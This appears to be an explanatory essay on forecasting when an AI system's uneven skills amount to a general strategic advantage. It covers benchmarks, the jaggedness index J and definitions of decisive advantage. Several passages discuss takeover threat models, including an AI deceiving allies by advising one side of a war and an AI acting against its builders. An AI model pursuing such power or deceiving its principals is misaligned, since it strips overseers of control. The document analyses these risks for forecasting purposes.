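# Forecasting when uneven AI skills add up to general strategic advantage

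## What uneven AI skill is and why it complicates forecasting

Jaggedness is unevenness in an AI system's skills, measured against human performance on the same tasks. A system may beat every living person at one task and lose to most adults at another, even when the two look about equally hard to people. This makes it harder to forecast when AI might gain a general strategic advantage, meaning the ability to achieve goals across many real-world domains better than the best-organised human groups can with the tools they have. Such goals require many skills at once, so a forecaster cannot tell from a system's best results when it will gain that advantage.

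One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that runs up to research level, and wrote that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems. No mathematician had managed to solve those problems, so on them, at least, AI has taken the field further than its best people had. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also mentions a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

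Yet GPT-6 Astra does badly at visual judgments that most adults find effortless. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents 522 questions about still images and videos, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars or why someone running for a bus has stopped. Twenty human annotators got 93.1% right, while GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, got 53.6%. Without the visuals, its score fell to 6.6%, so the questions do require sight.

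The weakness was still there in late October. By 22 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had moved into first place with 55.4% on the leaderboard posted by Scale Labs, one of the test's makers, but its lead was well within the margin of error. That leaderboard predates the November models. On 24 November, Kelly and colleagues published results on 544 much easier prompts, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but those five averaged 85.8% when they had to get every repeat and every close variant of a question right. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, a November model, led on this stricter measure with 92.4%. Across all 18 models tested, visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers.

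Both tests came out of a search for weak spots, so their results establish that weak spots exist but not how much real work they affect. Guo and colleagues kept 522 of 3,466 draft questions after three rounds of review that removed anything on which people disagreed, so a high human score was partly built in. Kelly and colleagues kept only seed prompts that at least one of five models had failed.

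### The basic terms

A capability profile is a system's measured performance on each skill in a stated list. A peak is a skill far above the rest of the profile, and the floor is the level the system reaches on every listed skill. Kelly and colleagues use "reliability floor" more narrowly, to mean how consistently a model gets easy questions right. The floor depends on which skills are listed, so removing the visual questions may raise GPT-6 Astra's floor with no change in the model.

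Part of that model's profile in autumn 2026 looked like this. The figure for remote work comes from Scale Labs' Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on economically valuable remote jobs.

| Skill tested | GPT-6 Astra | People on the same test |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, hardest tier of FrontierMath | 98% | not given |
| Remote work, Remote Labor Index | 20.8% | not given |
| Visual intuition: time and cause | 58.2% | 97.0% |
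| Visual intuition: physical and spatial | 53.6% | 94.9% |
| Visual intuition: social | 46.1% | 89.1% |
| Visual intuition: abstract and contextual | 55.6% | 89.2% |

Percentages from different tests are not on the same scale, so the gap between 98% and 20.8% partly reflects how hard each test's questions are. Only the lower four rows are direct evidence of jaggedness, because people answered the same questions.

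### Superhuman compared with whom

"Superhuman" means better than the best human performers at a stated task under stated conditions. People often use the word for much less, and the detail they usually leave out is the comparison group. In chess the choice of group makes no difference, because the best engines are rated about 3700, the best human player about 2840 and a serious amateur around 1500. In medicine it can matter. CheXNet, a program that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, outscored three of four radiologists in its developers' 2017 test. It was therefore better than nearly all adults, who cannot read an X-ray, and better than most of a very small sample of experts, but not better than the best of them. A forecast about strategic advantage needs a harder comparison than any of these, since the opponent is an organised team with its own software and specialists.

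The FrontierMath score alone does not meet this definition, because OpenAI reported no human score to compare it with. The solved open problems are better evidence.

Whether an AI system outperforms a specialist also depends on how much time the specialist has. A specialist might solve a research problem in a year but make little progress in an hour, so a system that beats a specialist given an hour may not beat one given a year. Extra time helps some skills more than others. In the test by Guo and colleagues, models spent an average of about 4,000 tokens (fragments of words) of reasoning on each question, and most still scored below 40% on things people take in at a glance.

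Measured skill also depends on the budget and on the software around the model, which engineers call a harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which the player must work out the rules and the aim of an unfamiliar environment by acting in it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 with a harness that let it carry forward its own notes. With a second harness, which also preserved the model's internal reasoning between steps, it scored 99.9% for $19,000 at a lower effort setting. The first score alone would have understated what the model could do by more than a third of the test. A score can also overstate a model's practical skill if the cost is ignored. In late 2024 OpenAI's o3 model did well on an earlier ARC test, but at roughly $3,000 a puzzle, when a person could solve one for about $5.

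A usable claim therefore names the task, the human group, and the time, money and tools allowed on each side. Most published claims leave out at least one of these, and a forecaster has to either find the missing information or treat the claim as weaker than it looks.

### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this unevenness before the current word for it existed. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that the perception and movement of a one-year-old remained very hard for them. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years but on abstract reasoning for only a tiny fraction of that time, so the skills people find effortless depend on the most machinery.

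Some of this still appears in the 2026 results. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failed answers by cause. They attributed 53% to errors in perception, 41% to inferring something the picture does not show, and only 5% to faulty reasoning.

Moravec contrasted broad kinds of skill, while the newer idea of a "jagged technological frontier" concerns similar tasks within one job. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues introduced the phrase in 2023, after a field experiment at the Boston Consulting Group. They randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus a short introduction to prompting. One set of consultants worked on 18 product-development tasks that the researchers judged to be within the model's abilities. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher in quality.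 The researchers gave the other set a business case chosen to be outside the model's abilities, and consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get the correct answer than those without it.

GPT-4 and the experiment's figures are long out of date, but one finding has lasted. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) summarizes it: the tasks AI helped with and the tasks it harmed appeared similar. The experiment also measured people using AI, so its losses reflect how the consultants used the answers as well as how good the answers were.

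### People are uneven too

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the policy researcher Helen Toner explains the frontier with a diagram in which a dashed line joins tasks that seem about equally difficult to us. AI does some of them easily and fails at others. Jaggedness therefore describes how AI's profile of skills compares with ours, and the human profile is only a convenient baseline. Measured against a computer, people would look extremely jagged, because they are very good at telling who holds authority in a room but very bad at multiplying ten-digit numbers. Even on questions chosen for human agreement, people's scores in the test by Guo and colleagues ranged from 97.0% on time and cause to 89.1% on social questions, which were also GPT-6 Astra's weakest area.

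Human skills are uneven too, but in a familiar pattern. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that one skill can often predict similar ones in people, but not in AI. An employer can safely assume that someone who does research mathematics can also count mugs. The same assumption about a model is sometimes wrong, and the failures occur in skills nobody thought to test.

People also make up for one another's weaknesses. A firm or an army combines negotiators with engineers, so the group's skills are more even than any member's. This makes an organised group a much harder standard for AI to meet than an individual expert. An AI system can offset its own weaknesses in the same way by working with people or other software.

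### Two expectations about the weak skills

Forecasters disagree about how long AI's weak skills will stay weak as AI improves. Some expect rising general ability to bring these skills above human level soon, while others expect important weaknesses to last even as the strengths grow.

The record of ARC-AGI-3 gives the first side some support, because a weakness that looked basic disappeared in less than eight weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's best model at 7.78% on 9 July 2026 and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, at 99.95% on 2 September. The choice of harness may explain part of that jump, but even with the simpler harness Astra scored 62.7%, eight times the July figure.

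The other support for this view is AI's growing role in AI research, since faster research should mean that weaknesses are fixed sooner. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. She interprets it as showing that AI has already pushed the company's progress past twice its fastest earlier sustained rate. She argues that if this speed-up leads to further speed-ups, naive extrapolation puts superintelligence less than a year away. The argument depends heavily on that condition. Research has bottlenecks of its own, and the automated researchers would need to be good at fixing what AI is bad at, including skills that are hard to test.

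Toner takes the second view but allows that the first may turn out right. She expects AI to keep struggling where success is hard to verify, the relevant context is hard to give to a model, an adversary is involved, or the job is partly physical. She also thinks AI could eventually outperform people at most or all things, and that the years before then could be very disruptive. Her disagreement with the first side is about order and timing. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark trends with what OpenAI and Google see in their own work. His measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The benchmark estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Since the two sets of tasks differ in kind, the ratios show how much a tidy test can overstate a model's ability, but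 not that messy work will stay out of reach.

A model by the economist Joshua Gans suggests that the two sides are partly talking about different things. He pictures an AI system's knowledge as a bridge in which the pylons are tasks it has mastered and the planks between them sag. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the way on the long ones, so the average they experience is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons shrinks the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The walker still spends 80% of the way on the longer spans, and Gans concludes that scale raises reliability without changing the shape of the unevenness. But if anything under 6 metres is safe, every span is now safe. Skills can therefore stay uneven while each weak one passes the level that a given goal requires. The dispute that matters for strategic advantage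 is about what that level is and whether real weak skills improve in proportion to the strong ones, as this example assumes.

The two expectations lead to different estimates even from the same starting point. Suppose, for illustration, that a goal requires five skills that are now weak, and that each has an 80% chance of reaching the required level within three years. If one underlying ability drives all five, they arrive more or less together, and the chance of having the full set is close to 80%. If a separate obstacle holds back each skill, the chance is 0.8^5, or about 33%. A forecaster with the first expectation can follow one curve of general ability and expect only a short wait between the first dramatic peaks and a broad advantage. A forecaster with the second has to list the skills the goal requires, estimate each, and allow for a wait of years.

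However, lasting weaknesses in an AI system do not always delay strategic advantage. If people or ordinary software can supply the two or three skills the system lacks, an organisation that combines them with the system could gain the advantage while the system's weakest skills are still below human level.

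## State what would count as general strategic advantage

Before estimating a date for general strategic advantage, a forecaster has to settle who would hold it, over which opponents, and what would prove it. Researchers have not agreed on the answers. The 2025 research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* still lists as open questions what a decisive advantage would look like and how intelligent a system would have to be to provide one.

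### Bostrom's threshold

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. He also listed six "superpowers", or skills that would help an AI system gain this advantage. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, lists them as intelligence amplification (improving its own intelligence), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity.

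A system has one of these superpowers only if it substantially exceeds the rest of civilisation combined at that skill, whereas a "superhuman" system only has to beat the best performers. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano illustrated the gap with a project that has a billion-dollar budget. If its productivity rose 1,000-fold, the project would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and even a 10,000-fold rise would leave it with a modest share of world output. He thought a sudden change in which resources matter was a more realistic route, but still not likely.

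Bostrom's threshold is a poor forecasting target. By the time anyone could confirm world domination, the forecast would be useless. The definition also concerns what the holder could do, so a holder that never used its advantage might leave no evidence of it.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis made a different criticism, that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a large gain in power. Bostrom had compared the relationship between a future AI system and people to that between a person and a mouse. Davis asked whether it might be more like that between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have far bigger brains than mice but do not rule them. If he is right, high scores on all six skills would not show that a system has an advantage, and forecasts should be based on what it achieves against opponents.

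### Strategically superhuman agents

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a forum post by benwr from no later than February 2025, sets a lower threshold. It proposes tracking "strategically superhuman" AI agents, defined as those better than the best human groups at real-world strategic action. This is very close to general strategic advantage as defined here. benwr divides this skill into three groups, all typical of world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen.

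One group of skills is predicting the world, especially what people and organisations will do, and AI is already good at this. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared AI models with people at ranking 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter by how much money each would raise, while fundraising was still under way. The best model put 79% of pairs in the right order, against roughly 60% for the best human forecaster. But the people were 346 managers recruited online and three investors with business degrees, so the result doesn't show that AI is superhuman at this task. Professional analysts are a harder comparison. In *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026), the startup's system beat Wall Street's earnings estimates 40 times out of 50.

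Another group consists of social skills: persuasion, manipulation, delegation and building coalitions. There is much less evidence about these. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper published by OpenAI, lists as an open question what would enable AI to exceed people at devising strategy and negotiating tactics.

The last group of skills is planning and acquiring resources over years, and adapting the plan as circumstances change. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tested a short version of this by giving AI models a simulated software company, $1 million and 500 simulated days. The models had to set prices, fund research and negotiate with large customers without seeing how satisfied those customers were. As of June 2026, only three models had ever finished with more money than they started with, and a program following fixed rules beat them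 all. Newer models may do better, but the reported baseline is a program, so beating it would not show how they compare with people.

benwr's list omits hacking and technology research, which Bostrom's includes. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, support that choice, arguing that these are the skills of engineers and scientists and not of leaders. Yet an invention can decide a contest between leaders. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold, which could expose the submarines on which nuclear deterrence partly depends. A country with that technology might not need the better strategist. The safest course is to define the advantage by results and let the contestants use whatever skills they have.

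### Why artificial general intelligence is the wrong milestone

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do. It is probably the most common milestone in AI forecasting, but a system could gain a strategic advantage without being AGI. benwr gives the example of a system that cannot physically solve a Rubik's Cube but could pay or persuade someone to do it. Power may also shift before anyone builds AGI. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) gives several ways this could happen, including much more centralised control of armed forces and a new balance of power between companies and states.

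AGI might not be enough for general strategic advantage, either. A system that matched an ordinary professional in every field would count as AGI by many definitions, but it could still lose to a well-run team of the best professionals. Other definitions require AGI to beat the best person at everything, including many skills that are irrelevant to strategy and may take longer to achieve. Two forecasters can therefore give dates for AGI that are many years apart while agreeing about everything relevant to strategic advantage.

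AGI still has some use as a rough guide. Pruet and colleagues point out that the leading models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time. If strategic skill improves with them, a date for AGI would be a fair approximation of a date for strategic advantage. The results above, good for prediction and poor for running a company, suggest that a forecaster should check whether these skills do improve together before relying on that approximation.

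### Opponents who also have AI

One commenter on benwr's post objected that the human standard moves. If AI makes people better at strategy, an AI system has to beat ever stronger opponents, and might never do so however powerful it became. benwr agreed that the standard moves and added that it always has, since inventions such as crowdfunding also gave people new ways to coordinate. The commenter then suggested avoiding the danger by giving people better tools to keep them permanently ahead. benwr thought this possible but did not rely on it, because an AI system could use most of the same tools. The exceptions would be improvements to people themselves, such as brain implants.

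Barak and Edelman think people with AI tools could compete with AI working alone. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. They expect the all-AI firm to have little advantage, because the world is so chaotic that beyond some point extra intelligence stops improving long-range plans. As evidence they cite scores from Swedish army entrance examinations. Men who became chief executives of large companies had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and men who became doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much.

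The Swedish figures suggest that companies choose leaders for more than test scores, but we can't infer from them what a system far outside the human range would do. A small edge in planning can also matter, because gains can compound. If two companies start at the same size and one grows at 15% a year while the other grows at 10%, the first will be about 2.4 times as large after 20 years.

How far the human side's AI tools lag behind the system it is competing against probably matters more than whether it has any. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might give a state a decisive advantage over rivals with today's AI, but not over rivals whose AI is only slightly behind. A human team with access to the same system it is competing against could copy that system's decisions and do about as well. A forecast question therefore has to specify the lag, because a lag of zero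 makes the advantage almost impossible by definition and a lag of ten years makes it too easy to achieve.

### Strategy without money or access

benwr would consider humanity to have lost on the day someone creates an AI agent that has neither goals compatible with human interests nor enforced limits on its capabilities. Another commenter imagined a small agent of this kind running on a laptop without much money. It would achieve little, and the commenter assumed that humanity would not have lost yet. benwr replied that such an agent would not count as strategically superhuman. The definition concerns action in a real situation, so an agent has to have the resources to compete with the most capable human groups. The commenter remained doubtful, but agreed that a system with better strategy than people and, say, $10 billion could do a fair bit of damage.

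The reply works, but it means the definition combines skill with resources, which an AI system can gain years apart. An owner can transfer money to it in a day, but trust may take much longer, and greater ability can even reduce that trust. In an example from AI Impacts, a client might prefer a human accountant to a very capable AI system because the client can be certain that the human cannot hack the accounts. An AI system may also need a person to sign contracts for it. The forecaster should ask separately whether a system would win with equal resources and whether anyone will give it those resources.

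### Whose advantage it is

In much of the policy literature, the holder of the advantage is a state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as a country's ability to get the outcomes it prefers "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. AI would be the means, and a government would decide how to use it. In benwr's account and much of Bostrom's book, the holder is the AI system, which might act against the people who built it.

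These events have different probabilities. A state's officials and soldiers can fill the gaps in a system's skills, and the state already has money, legal authority and an army. But it has to put the technology to use. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. A rival state is also likely to have AI, and "advantage is necessarily relative" (*The Manhattan Trap*, 2025), so gradual progress would give one state a decisive military lead only if nobody interfered.

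People can also create an advantage for their state without gaining it themselves. Grace noted that the United States might have been able to dominate the world with its first atomic bombs, but that any small group within the project would have found it very hard to do the same.

In practice, it may be hard to tell who holds the advantage. One commenter on Grace's post credited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires to a few hundred men with better technology. Another replied that many local rebels had joined the Spanish, wrongly expecting to keep their position afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI system might win in the same way, by advising one side in a human war. Its allies would believe until the end that they held the advantage. A useful test is whether the organisation could still change the system's goals or switch it off, in which case the organisation holds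 the advantage.

### A weak question and a resolvable one

Here is a question that many people would recognise:

> Will AI be better than humans at strategy by 2030?

Almost every word of the question is open to dispute. Someone arguing for "yes" could already cite the Kickstarter results, and someone arguing for "no" could cite the simulated company. A more specific question can still have this problem. Pruet and colleagues narrow a broad question about computing and national power to whether a country with ten times its adversary's AI computing could make discoveries "at a decisively faster pace". This is much better, but two judges could still disagree about "decisively".

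The following version leaves much less to argue about:

> By 31 December 2029, will one version of an AI system have won at least 15 of 20 business contests, each against a different human team? In every contest, each side starts a real company in the same industry with $1 million and runs it for 12 months. Each human team has at least five members who have led companies of 250 or more employees, and it may use any AI product that was on sale a year before the contest began. The AI system makes its own decisions, and a person signs documents for it but gives no advice. The side with more cash after paying its debts wins. A side that goes bankrupt or breaks the law cannot win, and a contest without a winner counts against the AI system. An independent auditor publishes the results. If nobody completes 20 contests in time, the question is void.

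Because advice is banned, this question is about an AI system's own advantage. A version about a firm's advantage would let the firm's staff work with the system but leave the other rules unchanged. Equal capital and a person to sign documents answer the laptop objection, and the one-year lag fixes the human standard.

The human teams have to be live opponents because a fixed environment can give a misleading ranking. *FM-Bench* (2026) tested 15 models at running an organisation over a long period. In a scripted world, the best model scored 90.94, close to the 95.54 scored by a program that could see hidden information. But when the models competed against one another, ten of them won the league at least once, and the order of the models in the middle of the solo ranking changed.

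Using real companies prevents a system from winning by exploiting a simulator, and future sales, like the Kickstarter totals, cannot already be in its training data. Cash is a simple but incomplete score. In *CEO Arena*, Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) had eight AI chief executives compete in a shared market and found that one company could gain while the market as a whole lost. The rule against breaking the law excludes only some harmful ways of winning.

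The threshold of 15 wins limits the role of luck. If the two sides were equally good, the system would win 15 or more contests only about 2% of the time. Even a strong system, with an 80% chance of winning each contest, would fall short about 20% of the time.

The void clause is there because the starting capital alone would come to $40 million, and quite possibly nobody will pay it. Without the clause, "no" could mean either that AI lost or that nobody held the contests. But with it, the forecast applies only if someone thinks the contests are worth running, and sponsors may wait until they expect the AI system to win.

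Even a "yes" would cover only business, and only for a year. General strategic advantage extends to many domains, so a forecaster would want similar questions about others, such as negotiations and political campaigns. The human teams would also be much smaller than a government or a large company, so a system could beat all 20 and still be far less capable than either.

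## Measure the skill profile against human performance

Contests like the one above are expensive and may never take place, so a forecaster also needs evidence from tests of separate skills. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), all at Google DeepMind, propose a way to organise this evidence. They turn a set of test scores into a profile measured against people, and then into a single number, the jaggedness index J.

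### Choosing the skills

The first step is to choose a list of skills, and Morris and colleagues describe three kinds. One is a list of cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, usually grouped into ten to twenty categories taken from psychology. This list is short enough to read at a glance, but it may leave out skills that people don't have. It is also unclear how well a high score for memory or attention predicts success at real work.

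A list of practical skills, such as coding and writing, is easier to connect to a goal, but such lists can be too long to test in full. The US government's O*NET database has 232 work activities and the European ESCO classification has about 14,000 skills, so testers have to pick a few and may pick badly.

A list of deployed impacts covers the tasks people already use AI for. Policymakers may be most interested in this list, but a skill appears on it only after people have begun to rely on AI for that skill. This delay is a serious drawback here, because a board might not let an AI system run a takeover bid until long after the system could do it.

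Practical skills are probably the best starting point for forecasting strategic advantage, since a forecaster can work backwards from the goal to the skills it requires. benwr's three groups (prediction, social skills and long-range planning) could serve as the profile's headings. Cognitive abilities then help to explain failures, such as whether a model bankrupted a simulated company because it planned badly or because it forgot what its customers had told it.

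### Choosing the people

The next step is to choose a human baseline. Morris and colleagues suggest either a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) prefer a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. They would give them the same questions and tools as the AI system, then report the percentage of people the system outperforms on each of ten cognitive faculties.

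A system in the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring it to equal the best person tested, but the uncertainty in an estimated maximum is hard to quantify. Even their top result would therefore fall short of superhuman as defined here, and well short of what an organised team can do.

### From test scores to J

For each skill i, Morris and colleagues subtract the human mean μ from the model's score x and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people's scores vary. This gives a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the average person. They then clip it at a limit C, for which they suggest 3:

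> z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

Clipping prevents one extreme result from swamping the others, and it avoids infinite values on tasks that people can't do at all. J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all N skills, where z̄′ is their mean:

> J = √[ (1/N) × Σ(z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

J runs from 0 to C. A value of 0 means the model is equally far above people, or equally far below them, at everything on the list.

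The worked example uses two Gemini models that newer ones have since replaced. Its two tests are AIME 2025, a 15-question mathematics contest for strong high-school students, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z-score | Gemini 3 Pro | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
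| ARC-AGI-1 (visual reasoning) | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |
| Mean z-score | | | | 0.49 | | 1.38 |
| J | | | | 1.50 | | 0.91 |

With only two skills, J is half the gap between the z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the gap is about 3.01, so J is about 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro it is 1.82, so J is 0.91. The newer model improved by 1.49 standard deviations on the puzzles but only 0.30 in mathematics, which made its profile smoother.

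### What J misses

Two tasks show very little about a model, and Morris and colleagues present these only as an illustration. The fall in J comes entirely from one set of puzzles, since the gain in mathematics alone would have raised J. A different pair of tests could have shown a rise. Adding similar tests to the list can also change J. If the testers had added two more mathematics tests with the same result, J for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been 1.30.

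The example also mixes baselines by comparing the mathematics score with experts and the puzzle score with people in general. Suppose ordinary adults would average 1 on AIME with a standard deviation of 1.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro would then be 8.1 standard deviations above them. Clipping would reduce this to 3, and J would be 2.01.

Clipping removes information a forecaster needs about peaks. If chess players have an average rating of 1500 with a standard deviation of 400, the best human player, at about 2840, is 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the best engines, at about 3700, are 5.5 above it. Clipping reduces both scores to 3, so J would not change as engines overtook the world champion. In a normal distribution, about one person in 740 is at least 3 standard deviations above the mean, so the cap is far below the level of the best in the world.

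The tests also cap how far above the human mean a model can score. A perfect score is only 2.50 standard deviations above the mean on AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1. A model that made no mistakes on either test would have a J of 0.47 solely because these caps differ.

J also doesn't reflect which skills matter. A system that is 3 standard deviations above people at negotiating and 1 below them at identifying birds has a J of 2. A system with the two scores swapped would also have a J of 2, although the first is clearly the more formidable opponent.

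One remedy is to weight the skills. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 410 employees in six occupational fields about how much each of 18 cognitive capabilities mattered in their work. It combined their answers with capability profiles of six AI systems to estimate which work each system suited. A similar survey of diplomats or chief executives could supply weights for strategy. But as Prunty and colleagues point out, such weights are relative, so the result doesn't show whether a system reaches the minimum level a task demands. A system could get a good weighted score and still lack a skill the goal requires.

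A forecaster should therefore keep the whole profile, with unclipped scores, and treat J as a summary of it. A falling J is good evidence of broader ability only if the lowest scores are rising, because J would also fall if the model got worse at what it does best.

### The cognitive definition of AGI

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) ask whether an AI system matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They score it on ten equally weighted domains based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists developed from over a century of test data.

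| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

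The total score more than doubled in two years, while the score for memory storage stayed at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system that scored 90% in total but zero on memory storage would still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the skill profile alongside the total.

This scale stops at the level of a proficient adult, so it is useful for finding an AI's weak skills but provides almost no information about its strongest ones. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so GPT-6 Astra, which has helped solve open problems, could not score any higher.

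The total also depends on choices that the psychological theory doesn't settle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists several, including how to adapt human tests to machines and how to weight the domains. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would drop from 57% to 44%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable. A more basic problem for current models is that Hendrycks and colleagues' project site gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

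### Measuring what each question demands

A percentage score depends on how hard the questions are. Prunty and colleagues compare this with the high jump, where knowing that an athlete can clear two metres is more useful than knowing that she has cleared 85% of her attempts. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe, a method that measures how hard the questions are.

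Researchers wrote 18 scoring guides covering abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge, and features such as how unusual a question is. GPT-4o used each guide to rate every question from 0 to 5+. Each level is meant to be answerable by about a tenth as many people as the level below, so roughly one person in 1,000 could answer a level-4 question.

The researchers then gave the questions to the models and, for each scale, plotted each model's success rate against the level of demand, using only questions that demanded no more on any other scale than on that one. A model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. On knowledge of natural science, for example, Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 and got 62% of the selected questions right. Repeating the hardest questions 500 times would lower its success rate to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

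Zhou and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in April 2026, with results for 15 models on 16,108 questions. They used it to explain why one small DeepSeek model got 90.5% on one test of mathematical reasoning but only 13.3% on another, which demanded much more. They also found that many tests measure something other than what their names suggest. For instance, a set of civil service questions meant to test logical reasoning mostly measured knowledge.

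A profile of abilities is useful for forecasting because it can predict results on tests the model hasn't taken. Zhou and colleagues measured how often their method predicted a higher chance of success on a question the model got right than on one it got wrong. Guessing would score 50%. The method scored 84% on familiar kinds of task, 81% on new tasks and 75% on entirely new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o, but the closest figure in the paper is GPT-4o's score on the same measure for familiar tasks.

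ADeLe's link to human performance is weaker than it looks. The tenfold steps are a rule of thumb, and Zhou and colleagues leave checking them against people's results to future work. The questions are also text only, and very few are at level 5 or above, where a superhuman skill would show. Only about 300 of the questions used to estimate ability were about understanding other minds. Burnell and colleagues report a similar shortage of good tests for social cognition, so some of the skills most relevant to strategy are among the worst measured.

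### An index with human tiers

Another approach works out the skills from the pattern of scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many test results into one number per model, but one number cannot describe both people and AI well. Most people do almost perfectly on visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. A four-axis extension from late August 2026 addresses this by giving every test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. It treats nine groups of people, from the average human to committees of experts, as test-takers alongside the models. The expected score on a test is:

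> g + (1 − g) × S(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b)

Here g is the score from guessing, b is the difficulty of the test, and each a is the weight of one ability in that test. S is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

| Axis | Best AI models at the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities (long tasks) | about level with a skilled generalist |
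| Fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles) | above the average human, below experts |
| Legacy question answering | unknown, because recent models have not taken these tests |

This is the only one of these methods with a baseline resembling a team, because it includes committees, although a committee answering exam questions falls far short of a government or a company. Such comparisons can easily mislead. In the first row, every model since 2023 scores above the human baselines, including models that could not do original science. The tests behind that row reward breadth of recall, and even people with a doctorate in the field scored only 43% on one of the chemistry tests.

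The other rows are uncertain. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and test have a score, so the model needs extra assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. Even with them, four of ten runs gave a different answer from the one in the table. In those runs, the best models were close to passing every human group on long tasks but were below the average human on abstract puzzles, so the same data support two quite different profiles. The ADeLe Team also objects that the scale of this type of index can shift whenever new models or tests are added.

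### How tools change the profile

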